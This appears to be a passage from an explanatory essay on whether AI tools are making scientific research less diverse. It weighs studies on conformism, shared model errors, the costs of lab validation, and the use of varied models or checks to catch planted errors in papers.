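The personalised tool succeeds partly by design, because it knows everything about the user's project and what each change would achieve. A version that sometimes gave random advice did only slightly worse. But real researchers can't instantly recognise bad advice, especially outside their own field. If they adopt it and publish the result, the harm could be much greater than one lost round.

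### Could science stay diverse anyway?

One reply to these worries is that science was already conformist. *Study says AI narrows research focus* (Zou, 2026) reports that Hao's team started its study partly because of a documented decline in disruptive discoveries. In Bao and colleagues' survey, a hypothesis's probability of being true influenced whether scientists would pursue it more than twice as much as its novelty did. In *AI won’t fix a broken system*, Requarth quotes a comparison between using AI to speed up science and adding lanes to a highway when the holdup is a tollbooth.

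This is good evidence that AI didn't create the problem, but AI could still make it worse. Conformist laboratories that write their own analysis code will at least make different programming mistakes, but they may start making the same ones if they all switch to the same model.

Scientists could also try a wider range of ideas if a computer can test the unlikely ones overnight. The preprint *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) mentions evidence from particular research settings that AI can direct attention to neglected areas. It also describes two theoretical models by Gans in which moderately capable AI makes work in familiar areas easier, so scientists do more of it, and only highly capable AI leads them to attempt more novel research. If Gans is right, the narrowing that Hao and colleagues found could reverse as AI improves, but nobody has tested this on real scientists.

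Checking ideas is cheap only in some fields. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, point out that software can predict millions of crystal structures, but laboratories still have to make and measure the materials. They cite an estimate that bringing a new drug to market costs $2.6 billion. Generating ideas more easily doesn't help a company try more drugs if it can only afford the same number of trials.

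Using varied models or prompts might restore some diversity. Bao and colleagues found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, proposed a wider range of hypotheses than other models. They found no evidence that models from the same company think more alike than models from different companies, so switching companies may not add much variety. The evidence for varying prompts is weaker. Asking a model judge to adopt a particular scientist's perspective usually brought its ratings slightly closer to that scientist's, but this doesn't show that varied prompts would make research more varied.

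The best evidence for mixing systems comes from error detection. In Litvak's test on psychology papers, the systems together caught many more planted errors than the best one alone, but all of them missed some of the same omissions. A laboratory that wants a second model to check the first should test both on papers with known errors and count the errors both miss.
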